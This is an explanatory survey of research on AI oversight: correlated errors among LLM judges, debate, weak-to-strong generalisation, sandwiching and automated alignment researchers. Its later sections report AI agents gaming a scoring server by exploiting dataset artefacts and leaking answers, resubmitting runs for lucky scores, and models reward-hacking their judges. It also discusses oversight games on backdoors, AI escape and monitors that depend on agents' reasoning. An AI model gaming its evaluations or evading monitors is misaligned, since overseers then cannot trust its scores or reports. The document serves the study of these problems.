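Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard and 349 models on 12,032 questions from another. Two good models often agree because both are right, so the researchers measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On the first leaderboard, where each question had three wrong options, the models' wrong answers matched 60% of the time, while random mistakes would have matched a third of the time. On the second, they matched 42% of the time, against 13% by chance.

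Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar mistakes. More accurate models also shared more mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and architecture. When they used one model's answers to mark the others, less accurate models than that one scored too high and more accurate ones scored too low, much as in the example with models A and B.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, asked whether judges favour models that make similar mistakes to their own. They measured similarity as how much more often two models agreed than their accuracies alone would predict. Nine models then judged free-text answers to up to 8,707 questions without seeing the correct answers. The judges' scores correlated with similarity at 0.84 on average. Part of this reflected the judged models' accuracy,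 but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after controlling for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family gave a smaller Qwen model 71% and a Llama model 67%, although the Qwen model scored lower than the Llama model on the multiple-choice version of the test, at 41% to 51%.

Goel and colleagues found that mistakes became more alike across 130 models as capability increased. This could make weak-to-strong training less effective, because across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, students improved less when they and their supervisors made similar mistakes. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy between student and supervisor. A supervisor with different strengths can also teach a student things that the ceiling model gets wrong. On questions where the supervisor was right and the ceiling model was wrong, the students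 were right 42% of the time.

The cost of shared mistakes can be expressed as an effective number of votes. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of r, it is

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}$$

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), Kohli applied this formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. The average error correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best single member 71.8%. With independent errors, the panel would have reached about 94%.

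More sophisticated methods of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap, even when Kohli gave them the correct answers. Some of the apparent errors may be reasonable disagreements with the crowd, since people often differ about such sentences. But the effective number of votes was also about two on a separate test of choosing the better reply.

Newer and stronger judges also make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of replies where the better one was known. Each judge was 91–93% accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have by chance. Although they came from different companies, the three judges together provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

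Ten judgements from smaller open models (five models, each with two kinds of prompt) were equivalent to about 3.5 independent votes. Mixing strong and weak models increased the effective number of independent votes, but on this test the mixed panel was slightly less accurate than the three strong models alone (91.5% against 93.3%).

Treating correlated votes as separate evidence can also produce false confidence. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons between two sets of replies, a test that counted every vote separately found a significant difference, but a test that counted each question once did not. Evidence in a safety assessment can be correlated in the same way.

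Researchers could calculate these effective votes only because they knew which verdicts were wrong. Hossain and colleagues therefore recommend first checking the judges on a small set of trusted examples, which again requires true labels.

### People as judges

Training a model on human judges' verdicts can also teach it to persuade them. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Wen and colleagues showing that reinforcement learning from human feedback can encourage answers that are convincing but factually flawed. If the same people then evaluate the trained model, their approval may rise even though its answers are no more accurate.

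More recently, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found that changing only how one side was presented shifted the verdicts of 369 people by 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers had kept only changes that altered the verdict of at least one AI judge, so an arbitrary change would probably have less effect.

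Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, measured a similar problem with a language model as the judge. They trained a model on mathematics problems using only a smaller model's verdicts, and used the correct answers only to measure accuracy. Accuracy rose to about 73% and then fell, while the judge's scores kept rising. A developer without the correct answers would have seen steady improvement and could not have told when to stop training.

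### Helping the judge

All these judges worked alone. A weak judge might do better with help from decomposition or debate, two forms of scalable oversight.

In decomposition, the judge checks a large piece of work in small parts and combines the results. Each check is easier, but the chance of at least one mistake grows with the number of parts. If a judge is right about each of 100 parts 99% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will get all 100 right only 37% of the time. Checking the parts separately may also miss a problem in how they fit together. Two functions in a program might each be harmless but leak private data when they run together.

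Debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, uses two AI systems to direct the judge's attention, in the hope that lies are harder to defend than to expose. Suppose one system argues that a million-line program is safe and the other argues that it isn't. The second system points to the half where it thinks the fault lies, then to half of that half, and so on. After 20 steps, only one line is in dispute, and the judge can check it without understanding the rest of the program.

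Debate's value as a measuring tool depends on how accurate its verdicts are, so researchers test it on questions whose answers they know and the judge doesn't. They often compare it with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer. In a related design called sandwiching, a weaker group of people uses a model to try to match the performance of a stronger group.

Debate helped human judges in a recent study, but not enough to make them reliable. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, collected verdicts from 507 people in five experiments. The questions concerned unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half the judges began with a false general belief about their topic. The share of judges who chose the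 correct statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. With consultancy, the share did not change significantly (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

With only two options, 57.6% isn't far above guessing. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised the figure to 65.3%. Across the debate and group experiments, judges were right 75% of the time when they rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, but they were that confident in only 28% of their verdicts.

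Results for AI judges were mixed. When Carro and colleagues gave them no prior belief to hold, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of the small model Gemma-3-4B from 72.3% to 47.5%. Increasing the panel from three judges to seven made no significant difference. When the seven judges were a mix of models, discussion raised their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. In panels of copies of one model, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than judges in an incorrect minority corrected theirs, which is some evidence against the idea that the truth has an advantage in an argument.

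In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairings of a stronger debater and a weaker judge on programming problems and logic puzzles. One model proposed an answer, and a critic then agreed or disagreed with it. In three pairings, the judge scored 7 to 16 points higher with debate than with consultancy, on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. In the other two, debate made no difference.

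Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Most of the improvement came from judges endorsing wrong answers less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. They suggest checking both conditions before relying on debate, but checking whether the critic is better than the judge requires knowing the correct answers.

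A format less adversarial than debate may suit the weakest judges. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI advisers work through their disagreement step by step and present the judge with a consensus. For one pair of advisers, this format beat debate by an average of 6.3% with the weakest judge but did about 3% worse with stronger ones. If the advisers agree on something false, though, the judge doesn't hear the objection that a debate might have raised.

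Debate can also help during training. When Kenton and colleagues added a critic to their mathematics experiment, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer, and the trained model kept its peak accuracy instead of declining. The model peaked at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it. A model trained on correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap.

The performance gap recovered (PGR), as defined earlier, is measured from the supervisor's own score, unlike this figure. The judge could solve 66.7% of the problems itself, so the PGR would be about 0.56 without the critic and 0.76 with it. Keeping the model at its peak may be the more useful result, because when performance rises and then falls during training, developers without ground truth can't tell which version is best.

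### As the gap in capability grows

In most of these experiments, the judge is only modestly weaker than the model it judges. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate what happens when the gap is larger. They treated oversight as a game between an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat it, and had many pairs of language models play four such games. They fitted lines relating a model's skill in each role to its general capability, measured on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player 400 points ahead should win about ten games in eleven.

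For a system 400 points more capable than its overseer, the estimated success rates were:

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden opponent in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Detect hidden behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulation | 9.4% |

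Debate looks much better than the other games partly because a judge who tossed a coin would succeed 50% of the time, while a random overseer would almost never win the others. More encouragingly, judges in most of the debate tests improved as general capability increased, while debaters became no better at winning against them.

The estimates already allow for oversight in stages, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, and that model then checks one stronger still. Smaller steps make each check easier, but every check has to succeed. If failures were independent, five checks that each succeed 90% of the time would all succeed only 59% of the time. Engels and colleagues found that the chance of success generally fell as the final system became more capable, even when the number of stages was chosen to maximise it.

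These percentages are extrapolated from fitted curves and simplified games, so their exact values shouldn't carry much weight. For example, the programs in Backdoor Code were simpler than real software, and the models in Wargames were only playing a role. The differences between games are more informative, because they suggest that a good result for one kind of oversight is weak evidence about another, even at the same gap in capability.

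### Arguments too long to check

Debate relies on the honest side being able to find the flaw in a false argument. Critics worry about obfuscated arguments, which are persuasive but too difficult for the judge to evaluate. If a proof has a thousand steps and one is wrong, the opposing debater may have good reason to think the conclusion is false but be unable to find the bad step. A judge who checks one step at random has a one in a thousand chance of finding it.

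Changing the burden of proof doesn't solve this. If the judge accepts every argument in which nobody can point to a specific flaw, it accepts this false proof. If it rejects every argument too long to check, it also rejects many true ones. Asking for shorter arguments helps only when a short argument for the truth exists.

Theorists have tried to design debates without this weakness. Elasky and colleagues describe two proposals by Brown-Cohen and colleagues. The first, from 2023, is meant to let an honest debater win with a feasible amount of computation, even if its opponent has exponentially more. The second, prover-estimator debate from 2025, is meant to address obfuscated arguments. Elasky and colleagues didn't test either design, and they note that Buhl and colleagues' proposed safety case for debate still depends on assumptions about such arguments.

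Another reply is that long exchanges may not be necessary. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, and a single independent critique gave most of the benefit. But Kenton and colleagues found that an extra round helped a judge they had deliberately weakened, making it almost as accurate as the normal judge was with one critique.

Both studies used tasks with answers that a computer could check, and Kenton and colleagues expect debate to be harder to judge where no such answers exist. They also had to limit critiques to 150 words, because critics with no limit soon won almost every exchange. A critic can point out a mistake in a line of algebra in that space, but may need more to explain why a million-line program is unsafe.

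## Experiments in which the correct answers are held back

Researchers need some correct answers to tell how far to trust a formula or a judge. Most research on weak-to-strong generalisation therefore uses questions with known answers, which the researchers withhold from the student. The value of these experiments depends on how closely they resemble a task without known answers.

### The original experiments

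Burns and colleagues ran their experiments in 2023 with models from the GPT-4 family. Pretraining the largest model took about ten million times as much compute as pretraining the smallest. All of these models are now far behind the best ones, but later researchers have largely kept the experimental design.

The experiments covered three kinds of task. For language, the researchers turned 22 public datasets on subjects such as science, ethics and sentiment into yes-or-no questions. For chess, they took puzzles from the website Lichess and asked for the best first move. For reward modelling, the student had to predict which of two ChatGPT replies people had preferred.

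In almost every combination of task, supervisor and student, the student outperformed its supervisor. But the performance gap recovered (PGR) varied a great deal:

| Task | PGR with ordinary training on weak labels | Effect of a larger student | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Above 0.2, and often above 0.5 for the largest students | PGR rises | A confidence term in training |
| Chess | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, above 0.4 across some small gaps | PGR falls | Intermediate models |
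| Reward modelling | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Little change | Extra training on the text of replies |

More capable students recovered more of the gap in language tasks but less of it in chess, which makes extrapolation hard. Reward modelling is the closest of the three to how developers train assistants, and it had the worst results. Burns and colleagues list the difference between language and reward modelling as an open question.

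The chess results also show that harm done by fine-tuning can be missed when students are scored by PGR. The models' pretraining data included chess games, so the larger ones could solve many puzzles without fine-tuning. Some students with much weaker supervisors ended up worse than the same model without fine-tuning. PGR doesn't reflect this drop because it is measured from the supervisor's score, not from the student's score before fine-tuning. Suppose the supervisor solves 30% of the puzzles and the ceiling model 70%. A student that falls from 50% to 40% during fine-tuning still has a PGR of 0.25.

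An average over all questions can hide a similar problem. In a separate test of easy-to-hard generalisation, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on correct answers to easy chess puzzles only. Across the whole test set, the fine-tuned models did better than the versions without fine-tuning, but on the hardest puzzles they did about the same or slightly worse.

### Recovering more of the gap

The biggest improvement on the language tasks came from what Burns and colleagues call an auxiliary confidence loss. In ordinary training, the student tries to match the supervisor's label. With the confidence loss, it tries to match a blend of that label and its own current answer, rounded to yes (1) or no (0):

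$$\text{target} = (1-\alpha)\times\text{supervisor's label} + \alpha\times\text{student's rounded answer}$$

Suppose the supervisor gives a statement a 30% chance of being true, while the student leans towards "true". With α at 0.75, the value for the largest students, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or about 0.83, so training pushes the student towards "true" even though the supervisor leaned towards "false". α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, so the student learns the task from the supervisor before its own answers have much effect on the target.

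With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this method raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. The student copied fewer of its supervisor's mistakes, and in a few settings its answers matched the correct ones more often than they matched the supervisor's. The method slightly reduced the performance of smaller students. It also reinforces the answers the student was already more likely to give, so it can only help if those answers are mostly right.

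In chess, students did best when the gap between supervisor and student was small, so the researchers replaced one large step with several small ones. The smallest model labelled puzzles for a somewhat larger one, which labelled new puzzles for a third, larger still, which did the same for the final student. PGR improved, especially for the largest students. The same procedure helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all on reward modelling, where wide gaps hadn't reduced PGR.

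For reward modelling, Burns and colleagues first trained the student to predict the text of both good and bad replies, without showing it which ones people preferred. This raised PGR by roughly 0.1 to 0.2. However, the replies could come from people or stronger models, so the student may have seen better work than its supervisor could produce.

Weak labels can also improve a model in ways that don't show in its answers. On some of the language tasks, the researchers used correct labels to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts answers from a model's internal activity. The probe was 72% accurate on the original models and 78% accurate on models already fine-tuned with weak labels. Full fine-tuning on correct labels gave 82%. Fine-tuning on weak labels had therefore made the right answers easier to extract from the models' internal activity, although training the probe still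 required correct labels.

### How the answer key gets back in

None of these techniques worked well on all three tasks, so a developer with a new task and no answer key would have to guess which one to use.

The key can also influence when training stops. A student often improves at first and then gets worse as it learns the supervisor's errors, sometimes before it has gone through the training data once. On the language tasks, stopping when the student scored best against the correct answers gave a PGR about 0.15 higher than training to the end, and about 0.10 higher than stopping when it scored best against the weak labels, which is the only way to choose a stopping point without a key. If the supervisor scores 60% and the ceiling model 80%, as in the earlier example, a PGR difference of 0.10 equals 2 percentage points of accuracy.

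Burns and colleagues call it cheating to use the correct answers to decide when to stop training, and they didn't do so for their main results. Comparing this method with stopping by the weak labels gives an estimate of how much performance a developer gives up by not having the correct answers. For large gaps between supervisor and student, using the correct answers added about 0.15 to PGR with ordinary training and only about 0.05 with the confidence loss.

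The confidence loss also depends on the key in a less obvious way. It rounds the student's answers using a cut-off set so that exactly half become "yes". Half is the right share because the researchers had balanced their datasets, which required knowing the answers. Without a key, a developer would have to estimate the share from the supervisor's labels, and the estimate would be too high if too many of those labels were "yes". Adjusting the cut-off made little difference in most cases but a large difference in a few.

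### If the student can easily copy its supervisor

Burns and colleagues name two ways their experiments may be easier than the future situation they represent. They call one imitation saliency. A model that has read an enormous amount of human writing will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, including their mistakes. Training it on human labels might teach it to give the answer a person would give rather than its own best answer.

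The 2023 students had much less opportunity to go wrong in this way, because their pretraining had not taught them to predict the errors of small language models. Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to learn them. This raises PGR, but it may not hold when the supervisor is a person.

To see how much this could matter, the researchers made copying trivial by adding a sentence to every question that gave the supervisor's opinion and asked what the student thought. The average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. This is an extreme test, because real questions don't come with the supervisor's answer attached. But a model that can work out what a human supervisor would answer may be able to copy that answer almost as easily.

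The kind of mistakes in the labels affects how much a student improves on them, even when the number of mistakes stays the same. In one experiment, Burns and colleagues built supervisors from a subset of the student's own internal features, so that the student could reproduce their answers exactly. The student hardly improved on these supervisors. The researchers then made equally inaccurate labels with random errors. The student did much better than these labels because the errors had no pattern to learn.

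A PGR measured with one supervisor may therefore not carry over to another, even if the two are equally accurate. Human errors are often systematic, as with the physicists who believed in the aether, so random label noise is a poor model of them. Burns and colleagues suggest checking more directly by having third-graders supervise the strongest models and seeing whether the results look similar.

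### If the student has already seen good answers

The other problem is pretraining leakage. The language tasks cover common topics, so GPT-4's pretraining data very likely included simple science questions much like those in the test, along with their answers. The weak labels then only had to elicit knowledge that people had already written down. A system that surpasses people would have to rely on knowledge it had derived itself, which may be harder to elicit.

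One result suggests that much of the knowledge in these experiments was easy to elicit from the models. When the researchers showed the largest models five worked examples with correct answers, the models did about as well on many of the language tasks as they did after fine-tuning.

Burns and colleagues partly answered this concern with an experiment on images. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The students were models trained with DINO, a method that uses images without labels, so their training included no correct classifications. The researchers then used AlexNet's labels to train only a final layer on top of these models.

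| Student | Supervisor's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Strong ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller DINO model (ResNet-50) | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 0.58 |
| Stronger DINO model (ViT-B/8) | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 0.42 |

So a student can surpass its supervisor on a task whose answers were missing from its pretraining. This is only a partial answer, because photographs of dogs resemble one another even without labels, and programs that are safe to run may not share anything so obvious. As in chess, the stronger student recovered a smaller share of its gap.

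Yao and colleagues' results on pretraining checkpoints are also relevant to leakage. Only the later checkpoints beat their supervisors, and the better a linear probe could read helpfulness or harmlessness from a checkpoint, the better the student did. But as pretraining continues, a model is trained on more human answers and also becomes more capable in general. The experiment can't separate these two effects, so we can't tell how much of the success comes from leakage.

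### Replications

The basic effect has replicated well, but the techniques for enlarging it have been less reliable. EleutherAI used Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B and found a positive PGR on all 21 datasets where there was a gap to recover. The confidence loss did better than ordinary training on 16 of them, but its effect varied so much between datasets that neither of two statistical tests established a typical benefit (p = 0.135 and p = 0.079).

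This is consistent with the earlier finding, since Burns and colleagues also found little benefit at roughly these model sizes. EleutherAI also tried several other changes, such as training a fresh student on the first student's answers, but none gave a consistent improvement. One possible reason is that ordinary training already draws out nearly all of the model's knowledge about these tasks.

In the weak-to-strong experiments by Goel and colleagues described earlier, the students averaged 75.1% accuracy before training and their supervisors averaged 79.2%, so the "weak" supervisor was usually more accurate than the student at that point. The students averaged 82.5% after training on their supervisors' labels, and the ceiling models averaged 86.3%. These averages imply a PGR of about 0.46.

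Goel and colleagues argue that the usual ceiling is too low because it leaves out knowledge that only the supervisor has. If a question counts as correct whenever either the supervisor or the ceiling model answers it correctly, the ceiling rises to 89.2% and the same students' PGR falls to about 0.33, which shows how much PGR depends on the choice of ceiling. The higher ceiling is a generous estimate of what a student could achieve, since the student isn't told which of the two to follow when they disagree.

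*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) found the same pattern as the chess puzzles, with larger gains when supervisor and student were closer in size. A 7-billion-parameter student improved more under a supervisor of the same size than under a 1.5-billion-parameter one. However, larger students also gained more. A 7-billion-parameter student with a 3-billion-parameter supervisor improved more than a 3-billion-parameter student with a 1.5-billion-parameter supervisor. This makes it harder to predict what happens when the student keeps growing and the human supervisor stays the same.

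The confidence loss can be less effective on unfamiliar data. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested text classification on such data with two pairs of models. Ordinary training gave PGRs of about 0.11 and 0.30, while the confidence loss gave 0.01 and 0.18. A developer who chose the confidence loss because it had worked on the original language tasks would have done better with ordinary training.

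One method that combined several supervisors had PGRs of −0.29 and −0.43, so its students were less accurate than the supervisor used as the baseline. The best method, which also used several supervisors, reached 0.75 and 0.86. These differences in PGR correspond to small differences in accuracy, because the gap between supervisor and ceiling was only about 4 percentage points. The PGR of 0.11, for example, corresponds to an improvement from 68.2% to 68.6%.

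### AI agents as weak-to-strong researchers

This kind of research suits automation because a computer can score each new method without human help. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes what happened when AI agents took over the search for better methods. The work came from Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude.

The weak supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the strong student was Qwen3-4B-Base. The three yes-or-no tasks were predicting which chat reply people prefer, checking answers to mathematics problems and checking computer programs. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods on the chat task, and their best PGR was 0.23.

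Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same task. Each received a vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools, and they shared their findings and code. The researchers removed the correct answers from the agents' workspaces, but the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that returned a PGR. They reached a PGR of 0.97 after five days, with 800 hours of combined work at a cost of about $18,000.

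The comparison with the researchers isn't quite like for like, because the agents could invent new methods and had many more hours. But the result is far above the human one, and several of the methods are easy to understand:

- One method (PGR 0.93) used contrast-consistent search, which looks for a direction corresponding to truth inside a model without using labels. It then favoured students whose verdicts stayed the same when the two replies swapped places.
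- Another (PGR 0.78) estimated how likely each weak label was to be wrong, corrected the labels accordingly and trained the student on the result.
- A much simpler one (PGR 0.68) trained first on the labels that the supervisor was most confident about and then on all of them.

None of these three methods needs correct answers to run, but the agents needed the server's scores to find out which ones worked. A developer whose task has no answer key would have no such server, and would therefore depend on a method chosen on one task also working on another.

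The evidence on this is mixed. Wen and colleagues applied two methods from the chat task to mathematics and code, adjusting only their settings. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The second-best reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code. That method relied heavily on the answers the student gave before any training, which were much poorer for code.

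The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of preferences about helpful replies. The score improved by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic says this was the agents' most effective method, but the full report identifies the method as the label-correcting one, which had a PGR of 0.78.

This was one failed attempt with one method, so others might still succeed. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of asking the model which reply it preferred was too crude, and that a better one might have given the method more useful information. Still, the result shows that a high PGR on small models is not enough to predict an improvement on a large one.

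### What happens when PGR becomes the target

The agents also found ways to raise their scores that the researchers hadn't intended. Some exploited accidental patterns in the datasets or kept the luckiest of many training runs. Others extracted information from the scoring process, or found the answers without using the supervisor or the student. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries, but none of the researchers had predicted these methods, and when the researchers blocked some of them, the agents found new ones.

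On mathematics and code, some high-scoring methods that exploited accidental patterns in the data also did well on out-of-distribution questions. Researchers often use such questions to catch these methods, assuming that an accidental pattern will disappear when the questions change. But a pattern that comes from the way researchers build their datasets can survive the test, because the new questions may share it.

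These results show that PGR has a weakness as a target, because it measures how accurate the student is but not how it became accurate. A student can have a PGR close to 1 without learning anything from its supervisor, in which case the score is not evidence of weak-to-strong generalisation. On a real task without an answer key, the accidental pattern might be missing, and the method could fail without anyone noticing.

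Choosing the highest of many scores inflates PGR even when every method is legitimate. Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling model scores 80%, and 150 different students all have a true accuracy of 75%, which is a PGR of 0.75. If their errors are independent on a test of 1,000 questions, the best of the 150 will score about 78.6% on average by chance, for an apparent PGR of 0.93.

Repeated scoring also gradually reveals the key, because every PGR that the server returns carries some information about the answers. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their test set had in effect become a validation set, which researchers use to choose between methods. Limiting submissions stopped the unintended routes only when the limit was very strict, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work.

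The researchers recommend searching on several datasets at once and then testing the chosen methods on entirely new ones, as they did with mathematics and code. This is sensible, but each new dataset needs its own answer key. Anthropic hopes that methods found on crisp tasks, which are easy to mark, will eventually help to train agents that can evaluate fuzzy ones. The drop from 0.97 on chat to 0.47 on code, both crisp tasks, is a reason for caution about the much larger jump to fuzzy ones.

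### Ten alignment failures with benchmarks

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (August 2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 a broader goal in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. The agents had to find training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. The behaviours included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training).

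For each failure, the agents tried to improve scores on three to five public benchmarks. Like PGR, the measure is the share of a gap that a method closes, but this gap runs from the untrained model's score to a perfect score, so the calculation doesn't involve a weak supervisor. The agents couldn't use training data from a more capable model, and most of their methods trained the target model partly on its own outputs.

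Chen and colleagues added several protections that the April study lacked. The agents submitted trained models rather than answers and never saw the test questions. The score combined the benchmarks so that failing to improve on even one reduced the total to zero. A further benchmark remained hidden from the agents throughout, and another AI model inspected their code before each run.

The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure, according to Anthropic's short account of the study. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The chosen methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They reduced the bad behaviour in nearly all tests with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to draw out misbehaviour in another. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement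 didn't generalise.

This is stronger evidence than a high score on the target benchmarks alone, because Petri was not used to choose the methods for these tests. It also supports using several different measures as the target. But the hidden benchmarks were designed to test the same mechanism as the visible ones. A method that stops a model lying under pressure, for example, might not stop it lying when someone instructs it to.

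The agents also beat 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven failures for which the researchers had proposed ideas. Chen and colleagues don't regard this as a direct comparison. The researchers had up to eight hours to propose a method and couldn't improve it after seeing a score. The agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it has the same upward bias as the top student's score in the example above.

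Cheating was less common than one might have expected from the April study. A monitoring model flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%), none of which was among the researchers' reported results. In most of these cases, an agent had resubmitted the same method in the hope of a lucky score. The monitor relied partly on the agents' written reasoning, where they often discussed what they were doing. Chen and colleagues warn that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection and that others might.

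The check for side effects could rule out a collapse in ability, but it was loose enough to miss a substantial loss. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five cases. But with only 200 test items, a drop had to exceed roughly 11 to 13 points before a method would be rejected.

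In an experiment closer to the original weak-to-strong problem, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the resulting model scored 65% on a Petri audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. The winning solution used only about 2,400 training examples.

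However, the gap in capability was small, at 156 against 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The agent was also optimising the same Petri audit score that the researchers used to judge the outcome, so the audit was no longer an independent test. A method can improve this score without fixing failures that the audit doesn't cover.

The blog version of the study has a broader title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the paper's restriction to "well-characterized" failures is closer to what the evidence supports. Chen and colleagues say that benchmarks and audits are only proxies for how a model behaves in use, and that they didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. They add that some failures are too new or too rare to have a benchmark. Without one, the agents would have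 no score to improve, and the researchers would have no score they could use to detect a problem.

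## Tasks whose answers can be checked by other means

When a supervisor can't judge an answer, someone or something else often can. A doctor can assess medical advice that a layperson can't, a computer can check a proof too long for most people to follow, and later events show whether a forecast was right. On tasks like these, researchers can use real people as weak supervisors and still grade the student model's answers.

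### Sandwiching

In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra proposed the sandwiching design mentioned earlier. Researchers choose a model that is better at a task than one group of people and worse than another. The less capable group tries to get expert-quality work out of the model, and the experts only grade the result. For example, laypeople might train or question a language model until they thought its medical advice was good, and doctors would then say whether it was. The laypeople are in the same position as everyone would be with a superhuman model, except that somebody can tell them afterwards how they did. Cotra therefore wanted no data from the experts to be used in training.

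*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) tested a simplified version with ten people, five on each of two tasks. One task used exam questions from MMLU. The other used questions from QuALITY about a story of about 5,000 words, which participants didn't have time to read in the five minutes allowed. Participants in both tasks could chat freely with a 52-billion-parameter model that often made mistakes.

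| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, combined vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People scored higher with the model than they did unaided, and higher than the model did alone. If the unaided people are treated as the weak supervisor and the experts as the ceiling, individual participants working with the model closed about 55% of the gap on the exam and 63% on the stories.

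They were also too confident. On 84 of the 100 exam questions, the combined vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, but it was right on only 81% of those. Bowman and colleagues conclude that the method isn't good enough for high-stakes use.

Two features of the experiment made it easier than the real problem. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could find out which ways of questioning the model worked. Nobody supervising a superhuman model would have that feedback. However, accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves. The researchers also excluded one person from each task who had done better alone than the model. The design requires people who know less than the model, but excluding the strongest participants makes it harder to see when the model's help is useless.

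*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applied the design to a fuzzier task, in which non-experts steer a model that writes the requirements for software they can neither fully specify nor check. The study measures success by how close the result comes to what expert supervision achieves, so the ground truth is only as good as the experts.

*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) points out that when no single expert knows the answer, specialists can still rule answers out. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but be certain that it isn't the heart. Suppose each question has four options and a specialist rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. A model that answers wrongly will have picked that option a third of the time, so if specialists rule out 10% of its answers, it is wrong on about 30%. This gives an estimate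 of the model's accuracy without anyone knowing the correct answers. The estimate depends on specialists choosing at random, but real specialists may find some wrong options much easier to exclude than others.

Ordinary sandwiching stops working once the model is better than every expert. Cotra suggests that if the same techniques work in several subjects and for people of differing ability, there is no particular reason to think they would fail as soon as a model becomes slightly better than the best people. That seems reasonable for a small step, but the oversight games described earlier give reason to doubt it for a large one, since overseers generally did worse as the gap in capability grew.

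### A task on which models exceed people

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, dropped the weak supervisor. In their method, internal coherence maximisation, a pretrained model labels the questions itself, and an algorithm searches for the most coherent set of labels.

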